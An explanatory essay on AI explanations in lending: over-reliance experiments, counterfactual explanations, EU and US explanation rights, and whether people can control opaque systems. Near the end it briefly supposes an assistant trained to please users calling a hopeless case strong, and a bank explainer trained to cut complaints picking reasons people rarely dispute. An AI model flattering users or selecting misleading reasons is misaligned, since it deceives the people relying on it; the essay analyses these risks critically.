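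They tested this idea with mazes in five studies with 731 participants in total. Each maze had four exits, but only one could be reached from the start. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance, and participants made more correct decisions. Following a coloured line to see whether it hits a wall is much quicker than finding a route through a maze of that size.

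The researchers also wrote the same route out in words ("left, up, right, up"). This version contained the same information, but participants had to trace it through the maze step by step, and it did not reduce over-reliance. In a small exploratory study, the researchers made mistakes obvious by colouring the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw the coloured route accepted a wrong answer.

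Participants also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent. If the AI is wrong about one maze in five, a check that always leads to the right exit is worth an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents at the lower one. The studies usually paid $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate, the check is worth up to 30 seconds of a participant's time at the higher bonus but less than a second at the lower one, so it was reasonable to skip it for one cent.

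The maze is an unusually favourable case because a route that avoids every wall proves that the exit is right. This is true however the exit was found, and here there was no real AI to find it. The explanation helped people verify the answer, much like Claude's account of how it added two numbers, which described a valid method but not the one it had used. Few important decisions can be proved right this way. An employee can quickly confirm that an applicant missed three payments, but nothing in the file proves that refusing the loan was right.

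### Putting too much weight on one reason

Explanations can also make people reject correct answers. In the first of two studies in *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had 607 laypeople decide whether to invest with strangers. Each investment was 10 units of money and returned 20 if the borrower chose to repay, and nothing otherwise. Investors knew ten facts about each borrower, such as their patience and competitiveness.

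Participants first made ten decisions alone. They then made 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and half the participants also saw how much each of the ten facts had contributed to the prediction. Finally, they decided alone again about the first ten borrowers. The table shows the percentage of decisions that earned them the most money.

| | Before | With the AI | Afterwards, alone |
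|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The loss came mainly from very competitive borrowers. The explanations showed that competitiveness counted heavily against them, but for some, the AI still predicted repayment because other facts outweighed it. Participants who saw explanations overruled this prediction 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only the prediction. The participants with explanations in effect counted competitiveness twice, once in the AI's prediction and again in their own judgment. The applicant who read the bank's two-feature letter wasn't shown the +4.5 from everything else, but these participants saw all ten contributions and the overall prediction, and still gave one striking reason too much weight.

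Measuring trust would not have revealed the problem, because the two groups expected the AI to be right about equally often (71.8% of the time with explanations and 70.6% without). Measuring only over-reliance could even have made the explanations look beneficial, since people who reject more answers tend to accept fewer wrong ones.

The explanations kept influencing participants after the AI was removed, but mostly when they confirmed participants' existing beliefs. Participants distrusted competitive borrowers from the start, and distrusted them more afterwards. They also started out strongly trusting agreeable borrowers, although the AI gave agreeableness hardly any weight. They relied on agreeableness less while they could see the explanations, then went back to relying on it as before.

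Expertise didn't prevent this. In the second study, 153 people from the German property industry estimated apartment prices. Those who saw explanations changed their beliefs about what a balcony or a location adds to the price by an average of 299 euros per square metre, compared with 165 euros for those who saw only predictions. They moved about 50% closer to an explanation when it agreed with their earlier belief about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. This bias disappeared for beliefs they held with little confidence. Bauer and colleagues did not test bank staff, but a loan officer who has always distrusted frequent job changers could well react the same way.

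### What the combined evidence shows

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Combining many experiments makes it less likely that one unusual task determines the conclusion. The paper measures differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread within the groups. People with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference.

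Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for each task, people alone identified 81% of birds correctly, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. For fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI. An explanation can't easily replace this knowledge, and the people who lack it are usually the ones who need help.

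Comparing experiments with and without explanations is a rough test, because the experiments differ in many other ways. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) examines more directly what explanations add to an AI's advice, and finds a small additional gain on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains from AI support with explanations, so the true benefit may be smaller still. The type of explanation alone made no significant difference. Results are similar for saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered most to a network. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of these maps, reports that they sometimes help but commonly have no effect or even worsen performance.

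Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis* of 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that writes text or creates images. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

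That result is weak evidence that explanations help people catch mistakes, though it is the most encouraging so far. It compares people who have the AI with people who don't, so it would also appear if explanations persuaded people to accept more answers from a stronger AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they made many such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. AI agents found, read and coded the papers. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, and they acknowledge that the second AI they used to audit the work may make similar errors.

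Another weakness of this research is that studies of how people work with AI often last only a single session, according to *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (2026). Someone who reviews loan decisions every day might learn which explanations to distrust, or might stop reading them.

### Explanations that sound right

In principle, a faithful explanation should reveal mistakes better than a merely plausible one. For example, it could show that an AI refused an application because of the hour it was submitted. But many experiments can't test this. Reinhard and colleagues found that only a few of the papers they reviewed used a working AI system. Many others used mock-ups, which gave the researchers more control but had no inner workings for an explanation to match.

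Bansal and colleagues' experiment partly compares explanations based on the model with explanations that aren't. For the reviews, some participants saw words that a standard method had picked out by testing the real model, while others saw phrases that one of the researchers found convincing, regardless of how the model worked. Participants clearly preferred the researcher's phrases, but their decisions were about equally good with both. For the test questions, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer, right or wrong, in the same tone and at the same length, so a reader couldn't judge an answer by the quality of its explanation.

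In 2024, Pafla and colleagues compared explanations from people, from ChatGPT and from methods that calculate which words influenced a model. Participants found words highlighted by people more helpful than words picked out by these methods. But participants who trusted the AI and its explanations more tended to do worse at the task. The researchers describe a dilemma in which explanations that seem more helpful can do more harm when they support a wrong answer.

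Language models make this dilemma more pressing because they can write a fluent argument for almost anything. In a 2025 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. When the model explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer. As models write better, they will contradict themselves less often, which could remove one of the few warning signs readers have.

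In the same year, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

It is less clear whether charts or feature lists would be better than text. Reinhard and colleagues cite a study by Chien and colleagues in which summaries in ordinary language were more effective than graphs. In the maze studies, by contrast, the same route helped as a picture but not as text. These results are compatible if the best format depends on the reader's task. A line drawn on the maze shows the mistake where it happens. If the evidence is a clause in a contract, a sentence that quotes the clause may do the same, while a chart would leave the reader to find it.

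### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's answer or explanation. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of doing this, including delaying the AI's answer and requiring people to decide first. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. People also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

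In the 100-case example, suppose a reader accepts 76 right answers and 19 wrong ones. When they have to decide before seeing the AI's answer, they accept 68 right answers and 11 wrong ones. They catch eight more mistakes but reject eight more right answers, so they still make 77 correct decisions. The bank also loses much of the time the AI was meant to save, because an employee who decides first has to read every application in full. Deciding first could still be worthwhile if wrongly accepting an answer does much more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

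Another remedy is to show the case against the AI's answer as well as the case for it. Bansal and colleagues did this by highlighting the most positive and the most negative words in each review. In their pilot study, this reduced both the harm when the AI was wrong and the benefit when it was right. They then tried an adaptive version that showed both sides only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their decisions didn't improve significantly. People who doubt the AI's answer still have to work out a better one, which is especially hard when there are four to choose from.

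In a study of 80 people by Chenglei Si and colleagues, language models explained why a factual claim might be true and why it might be false. This made people less likely to follow a model when it was wrong, but they were not significantly better at judging the claims than people who used a search engine. Arguments on both sides also take longer to read. And if the model can argue well for any answer, the two arguments may not help the reader decide between them.

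An explanation can also include information about its gaps, such as uncertainty in the model's answer or a missing relevant document. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI. When the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and gave more correct answers themselves. Steyvers and colleagues also found that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the explanations reflected the model's actual confidence.

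This remedy works only if the model expresses doubt about the answers that are more likely to be wrong. If it hedges every answer, readers learn to ignore the hedges or to reject too much. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the model's confidence scores were poor at first, and the researchers had to correct them based on how often the model was right. After the correction, seven of the model's eight mistakes were in the half of the 50 beer reviews where it was less confident.

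Confidence scores could save people a lot of work. Suppose someone accepts the AI's answers on the 25 of 50 reviews it is more confident about, without reading those reviews, and judges the other 25 alone. The AI gets 24 of the confident ones right. If the person gets 82% of the rest right, the usual rate for people working alone, the total is about 44.5 out of 50, or 89%. That matches the accuracy of people who had the AI's help on all 50. The estimate is too high if the reviews the AI is less confident about are also harder for people. The person would also miss the AI's one mistake among the confident answers, and in a hospital that might be the mistake that matters most. Even so, a score that shows people which answers to check may help more than a written explanation of each answer.

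Both of Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses lend some support to dividing the work between people and the AI instead of having a person review everything. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, too few for a reliable result. In the larger 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, even compared with whichever of the two did better alone.

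### When an explanation improves decisions

An explanation is most likely to improve a decision when it shows the AI's mistake and the reader can find that mistake with less effort than deciding alone would take. Suppose a bank's model refuses an application because of three missed payments in March, and the explanation links to the account records. An employee who clicks the link can see within seconds that the payments belong to another customer with the same name. But employees need a reason to click, and they may not bother if the bank rewards them only for the number of cases they finish.

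The same explanation helps little if the payments are real but the model gives them too much weight. To notice the error, the employee needs to know something about lending that the model doesn't account for, and to correct it they need the authority and information to reach a better decision. If the relevant fact, such as a new job that starts next week, is missing from both the application and the explanation, the explanation doesn't help at all, and writing it better would only make the employee more comfortable with the refusal.

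The bank can test its explanations on 100 past cases where it knows the right answer. Suppose employees without explanations accept 70 of the model's 80 right answers and 14 of its 20 wrong ones, and employees with explanations accept 76 of the right answers and 19 of the wrong ones. Correct decisions rise from 76 to 77, but employees catch only one of the model's mistakes instead of six. To notice that drop, the bank has to count accepted right answers and accepted wrong answers separately.

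## What can a person do with an explanation of a decision about them?

The bank can test its explanations on 100 past cases, but a refused applicant has only one case, did not choose the model and can't look inside it. They can use an explanation to change their circumstances and apply again, if it tells them what would get them approved, or to contest the refusal, if it tells them what the bank got wrong. The same explanation may not provide both. For example, an applicant who is told to wait six months may never learn that the bank refused them because of somebody else's missed payments.

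### The smallest change that would have altered the outcome

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have altered the decision, for example: "With six more months in your current job, you would have got the loan." Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The usual aim is to find the smallest change that is enough. If **x** is the application, f gives its score and the bank refuses scores below zero, the task is to find an altered application **x**′ that minimises

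d(**x**, **x**′) subject to f(**x**′) ≥ 0.

The distance d has to combine months, euros and other units. One solution is to divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, and add up the results. Suppose applicants' time in the job typically differs from the median by four years, and the amount they want to borrow by €5,000. Six more months in the job then count as 0.5/4 = 0.125, and borrowing €2,000 less counts as 2,000/5,000 = 0.4, so the six extra months are the smaller change.

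A computer can find **x**′ by running the model on many altered applications, without anyone having to understand the model. The result is exactly right, but it covers only one other application. The applicant can't use it to work out what would happen if they stayed in the job for six months and also moved house.

### Why the advice can fail

In the earlier loan example, the applicant's score was -0.5. Suppose that each of these changes would raise it to zero, which is just enough for approval:

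| Change to the application | What it costs the applicant | What the bank gains |
|---|---|---|
| Six more months in the current job | A six-month wait | Little |
| Borrowing €2,000 less | A cheaper car | Less risk, but less interest |
| Buying the bank's payment insurance | A monthly premium | The premium |
| Earning €300 more a month | A pay rise or a new job | A safer customer |
| Being five years older | Not possible | Nothing |

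All five counterfactuals are true, so the bank can't use faithfulness to choose between them. The distance formula ranks the six months above the smaller loan, but someone who needs a car next week would rather borrow less. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan warn that choosing which explanation to give gives the decision-maker considerable power over the person who receives it. Listing every option isn't practical, because with 100 features there are 166,750 ways to pick one, two or three to change.

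The last row of the table offers no recourse, because nobody can change their age. Developers can prevent the search from changing such features, as Berk Ustun and colleagues did in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019). For some applicants, the search will then find no change that would reverse the decision. This result doesn't help those applicants, but a regulator may want to know how many people a model refuses whatever they do.

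A feasible change may also have side effects. Suppose the applicant has been in their job for a year, and each year there is worth one point. If they move to a new employer to earn €300 more, they gain half a point for income but lose one point for time in the job. Their score falls from -0.5 to -1, although they did what the bank suggested. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues argued in 2021 that recommendations should account for how one change causes others. That requires knowledge about people's lives that a repayment model usually doesn't supply.

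The bank may also update its model before the applicant has finished waiting. The smallest sufficient change is the one an update is most likely to undo, because it leaves the applicant exactly at the cut-off. Suppose an update shifts each applicant's score by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of half a point. An applicant who waits six months then has a 50% chance of approval. Waiting a year would put them half a point above the cut-off before the update and raise their chance to 84%, but the bank may update the model a second time during the extra six months.

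The bank could solve this problem by promising to approve anyone who meets its stated condition within a year, as long as nothing else about them has got worse. The bank, which decides when to update its model, would then bear the risk of an update. Without such a promise, the applicant learns from a counterfactual only what the current model would approve, and the bank may replace that model before they come back.

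### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Under Article 22, people generally don't have to accept such decisions, but exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, they can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

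The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and gave her a score suggesting that her credit was very good. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was false.

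An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The EU court instead held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, and the complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The court added that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A single counterfactual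 is probably not enough, though, because people must also be able to understand which of their data the company used.

Under the judgment, an explanation must therefore be both faithful and comprehensible. The words "actually applied" mean the agency cannot claim to have used equal weights if it did something else, and the Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the two results differed, if they did. The Court did not ask whether a reader could predict the system's other decisions. But it held that the right exists so that people can effectively contest the decision, and an explanation that leaves them unable to do so would fail.

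It is less clear how CK could find out whether an explanation is faithful. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether she must receive enough information to check this herself, and the Court's answer doesn't require that. The Court did reject an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. If a company objects that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. This procedure could catch an unfaithful explanation, because an official with an expert's help can read a formula that CK can't.

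But getting an explanation through the courts takes time. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, the EU judgment came more than five years later, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people would go through this for a phone contract, so the judgment will probably help later applicants more than it helps CK.

A bank could also avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by having an employee sign off each refusal. The Court narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

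### The AI Act's new right

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a company or authority bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The affected person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the decision must have both legal or similarly significant effects and an adverse impact. Under the Act, the person judges whether the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

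This right can apply even when an employee made the final decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right. It clearly requires explanations to be comprehensible. It only implies that they must be faithful, since a false account of the system's role would hardly be an explanation of it. A bank might try to comply by writing that the model's score was decisive and that it refuses all applicants who score below zero. That would describe the AI's role correctly without telling the applicant why their score was low. A court may require more, but the wording is weaker on this point than the judgment in CK's case.

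It is hard to say when the right under Article 86 takes effect. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. But the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte warns in *Digital Omnibus AI* against assuming that every deadline has moved. On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

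Applicants may still get little from Article 86 before December 2027. The postponed sections of the Act include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and without that classification a bank can argue that Article 86 doesn't apply. The European Parliament and Council also kept an exemption for systems already in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that introduces a credit model in 2026 and never substantially redesigns it might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, even if they aren't redesigned.

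### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. It can't just reply that the applicant's score was too low. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that this duty still applies when lenders use an algorithm too complex for them to understand. The circular only interprets the law, so the duty doesn't depend on it.

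The official commentary on Regulation B has strict requirements for faithfulness. The lender must give reasons it actually considered and can't leave out a principal one, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against them, the lender has to tell them. But the commentary requires little comprehensibility. More than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful, according to the commentary, but the lender can give a reason as brief as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

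The bank's misleading two-feature letter would probably comply, since both of its reasons were real and important.

The commentary also leaves lenders some choice over which reasons to name. For example, they may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets -2 for time in the job and 0.2 for savings. People who only just passed average -1.8 and 1.0, while all applicants average -0.5 and 0.9. By the first method, savings are the bigger problem (0.8 points short, against 0.2). By the second, time in the job is (1.5 points short, against 0.7). If the letter has room for only one reason, the applicant will either start saving or stay in their job, depending on which method the lender chose, and they are never told about that choice.

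### Would a more accurate model be enough?

These laws assume that people are owed an explanation, which some philosophers dispute. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out their case. Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors often use effective treatments without knowing why they work, and that patients suffer if hospitals choose a less accurate system because it is easier to explain. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that explanations aren't needed to detect discrimination, since it shows up in the pattern of outcomes. On this view, a refused applicant should want the bank to use whichever model makes the fewest mistakes.

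Buijsman replies that even someone who cares only about outcomes should look beyond the model's accuracy, because people may use the model badly. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate AI did worse than those with a 75% accurate one because they made less effort. People also need to know what went wrong so that they can correct mistakes after the decision.

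Suppose an opaque model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 loan decisions and a more explainable one makes 60, and half of each model's mistakes are wrongful refusals. If applicants without explanations get 5 of their 25 wrongful refusals overturned, 45 mistakes remain. If applicants with explanations get 20 of their 30 overturned, 40 remain, so the less accurate model ends up with fewer mistakes. But nobody contests a loan they should not have received, and some appeals that should fail will succeed.

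Only experiments can show whether real explanations make that much difference, and the ones on over-reliance are not encouraging. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results after all these effects, the outcome-based argument supports using it. He also thinks that today's methods often don't explain models well enough to test what a good explanation could achieve. He may be right, but then the argument depends partly on explanations that nobody can provide yet.

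### Running one's own life

Other philosophers hold that explanations matter even if they don't improve outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on *informed self-advocacy*. People need to know the rules so they can pursue their goals within them, and they need to know what happened so they can hold others to account for mistakes. Bram Vaassen makes a related argument from personal autonomy, the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals. If applicants can't find out what would get them a loan, they can't plan for one, however accurate the bank's model is.

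One objection is that general information about a system might be enough to challenge a decision. A bank could publish what its model is for, which data it uses, how often it is wrong and how to appeal. Buijsman, who has proposed a transparency framework of this kind, thinks it helps people challenge the system as a whole. It doesn't help someone who accepts the system but believes it got their own case wrong. They may agree with the bank about every fact and still object to its reasoning, which they can't do without knowing what it was.

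Self-advocacy includes planning and holding the bank to account, which call for different explanations. A reliable counterfactual may be all the applicant needs to plan, even if they don't know how the model works. But it can hinder them in holding the bank to account, because it directs attention to what the applicant should change and away from what the bank did.

Buijsman proposes explaining the decision rather than the model. He describes a health insurer whose AI approves straightforward claims and passes the rest to employees, who decide without the AI's help. Every customer whose claim is rejected can then get reasons from the employee who rejected it. This works well for claims that an employee can judge unaided, but the AI still decides who gets paid immediately and who waits for a human decision. If it makes more people from one ethnic group wait, no employee can explain why.

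### What the public is owed

Lazar thinks that the powerful owe explanations primarily to the political community, and only secondarily to the person a decision concerns. He asks us to imagine a state that governs well but whose citizens can't find out whether it follows its own rules. He argues that such a state lacks legitimacy, because citizens authorise others to govern them within limits, and they can't enforce those limits if they can't tell whether they are being respected. Authorising someone to exercise power in secret is like consenting to something without knowing what it is. He concludes that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to work out whether those in power are using their power properly.

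His example of Robodebt, an Australian government system that sent people demands to repay welfare benefits, shows why individual explanations may not be enough. The system averaged people's income over time. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when they drew benefits. The system would spread that income over 26 fortnights, at 1,000 dollars each, so they would seem to have been earning while on benefits. Someone who received such a demand might think it was a mistake in their own file. Once the averaging rule was public, anyone could see that it was wrong for everybody with an irregular income.

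Lazar requires the powerful to be able to explain a decision when asked, but not to explain every decision. The public needs to know which rules and data a system uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the data would reverse a decision, and who is responsible. He doesn't require a detailed account of the model's inner workings. Journalists, researchers and regulators can do much of the reading, so the limits of any single reader matter less.

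He also answers the argument from medicine. Researchers can test a treatment in controlled trials, and patients usually have good reason to trust that their doctor wants the same outcome they do. Neither is true when a judge keeps a defendant in jail because of a prediction. Nobody will ever know what that defendant would have done if released, and the authorities' interests may differ from the defendant's. A lender is somewhere in between, because it can observe who repays, but only among the people it accepted, and it profits from charging more.

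Lazar's argument is most convincing for governments and for companies that set the rules for large parts of society. A small bank with many competitors hardly governs anyone, but a credit agency whose scores decide who gets a loan, a flat or a phone comes closer to doing so. His view also gives the applicant less than they might hope for, because the public can have a good explanation of the bank's rules while the applicant still doesn't know why they were refused.

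### Who chooses what the applicant reads?

Whichever argument is right, the bank's system usually chooses which few of the true facts about a decision to tell the applicant. Even if it never lies, it can recommend payment insurance instead of a smaller loan, or name the reason that people are least likely to dispute. If the bank trains the system to reduce complaints, it will learn to give explanations that reduce complaints. This may happen without anyone intending to mislead applicants, because an explanation that ends a dispute looks good in the bank's statistics.

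Applicants could have more say in which plan they are given. In *GAM Coach* (2023), Zijie Wang, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested a tool that let people indicate which of their circumstances they could change and by how much, then searched for a plan that would get them the loan. The 41 participants preferred these tailored plans to generic ones. But they were imagining that a lender had refused them, so the study can't show whether such plans lead to more loans. The tool also needs the lender's model, so the lender still decides whether people can use it.

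A language model working for the applicant could compare the bank's letter with the applicant's account records, point out that two of the three missed payments aren't in them, request the data under Article 15 and draft an objection. It would look for the bank's mistakes as well as for things the applicant could change. But it would have far less information than the bank's explainer, because it would be working from only the letter and the applicant's own papers. Any reason it gave for the model's refusal would be a guess based on what banks usually do.

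Such assistants can also fail the people they are supposed to help. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its product did as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. An assistant trained to please its users may tell them that a hopeless case is strong. If the assistant is free, the company behind it may earn commission from other lenders, and so have a reason to make it suggest applying elsewhere instead of appealing. If the assistant and the bank's explainer run on the same language model, the assistant may miss the same errors the explainer missed.

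Researchers could test whether an assistant helps by offering it to a random half of a group of people who have received real refusals. They would need to record how many wrongful refusals each half gets overturned and how much time people spend on appeals that fail.

An assistant with many users could compare their cases, which no single applicant can do. The Vienna expert wanted CK to see other people's scores because she could learn almost nothing about the rule from one score. Those people had not agreed to share their data with her, but users of an assistant could agree to pool their letters and outcomes. If 200 customers of the same bank did so, the assistant might find two people with the same income, debts and missed payments, only one of whom got the loan. People with a grievance would be more likely to join, so the pool would give a poor estimate of how often the bank refuses people.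 Users could still ask the bank to explain a specific pair of cases, and a person can check that the two applications match without trusting either side's AI.

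## Can people control a system they do not understand?

Two customers of the same bank don't need to know how its model works to show that their applications match but their outcomes differ. People also take medicines and fly in aircraft that they can't explain. If control doesn't require comprehension, it matters less that readers can take in so little of an explanation. How much a person needs to understand depends on whether they want to predict what a system does, change it or stop it.

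### Predicting, changing and stopping

A bank can estimate how often its model makes serious errors without understanding the model. If it checks 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds no serious error, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 are seriously wrong. A model with a higher error rate would produce at least one serious error in such a sample at least 95% of the time. With 100,000 applications a year, there could still be about 300 serious errors, and the bank wouldn't know which applicants they would affect. The estimate also applies only to applicants like those in the sample. If the bank starts lending in another country, it needs to know something about what the model has learned.

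Some changes are just as easy. If the bank raises the cut-off from zero to one point, it will refuse more people, however the model calculates the scores. The bank can also retrain the model on corrected examples, and the learning procedure will adjust the weights without anyone choosing them. Changing only one thing is much harder. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English speakers in Russian, the auditors had to trace the problem to faulty training data before anyone could correct the cause.

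Stopping a system requires the least knowledge of how it works, but the person has to know when to stop it and what will happen when it stops. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car obeyed instantly in the fast lane of a motorway, the passenger would be in control but might be killed.

Yampolskiy argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. He considers the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that case would also work for easier ones. But a failure in the hardest case is weak evidence about the easier ones, and he accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully controllable. A loan model or a current language model lies between these two cases, and people can control such systems in several ways without explaining them.

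### Using a model that people can read

The bank could avoid the problem by using an *interpretable model*, whose form is restricted so that people can follow it, instead of an opaque one. Rudin (2018) recommends this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She objects to relying on a separate explanation of an opaque model because, if the explanation is right 90% of the time, a defendant or an applicant can't tell whether their own case is in the other 10%.

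Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess defendants. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. She reports that a model with three if-then rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS does. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, but they would easily notice such an omission in a three-rule model.

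Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim is strongest for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income, and recent evidence mostly supports it. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an *explainable boosting machine*, which learns a curve for each feature and adds up the results, much like the bank's model with 100 features. It scored 0.8430, while four less interpretable models scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. It assessed 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, compared with 19 minutes for the best of the four.

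Other results are less favourable. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a new kind of opaque model for tables often does better than older methods. In *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be interpretable beat simpler readable models on nearly all datasets, but was slightly less accurate than a leading opaque method on some. Choosing the simplest model can therefore reduce accuracy. A bank also can't know in advance which readable model to choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best for yes/no decisions.

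Being able to read a model also does not guarantee being able to predict its output, as the experiments with apartment prices showed. A readable model mainly helps engineers, regulators and journalists, who can examine the real rules instead of an approximation. They can do so only if the owner publishes the rules, and Rudin observes that companies that sell individual predictions could lose their profits by publishing them.

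Some tasks have no readable model to choose. For example, nobody has a readable set of rules that writes reports or computer programs as well as a large language model does. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in recognising images, although she thinks developers can build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy.

### Checking the result instead of the reasoning

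When people can check a result directly, it doesn't matter how opaque its source is. The programming language Lean, for example, lets people write theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. The checking is done by a small program called the kernel, which people can inspect. A proof may be far too long to read and come from a model that nobody understands, but the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from the rules.

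On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

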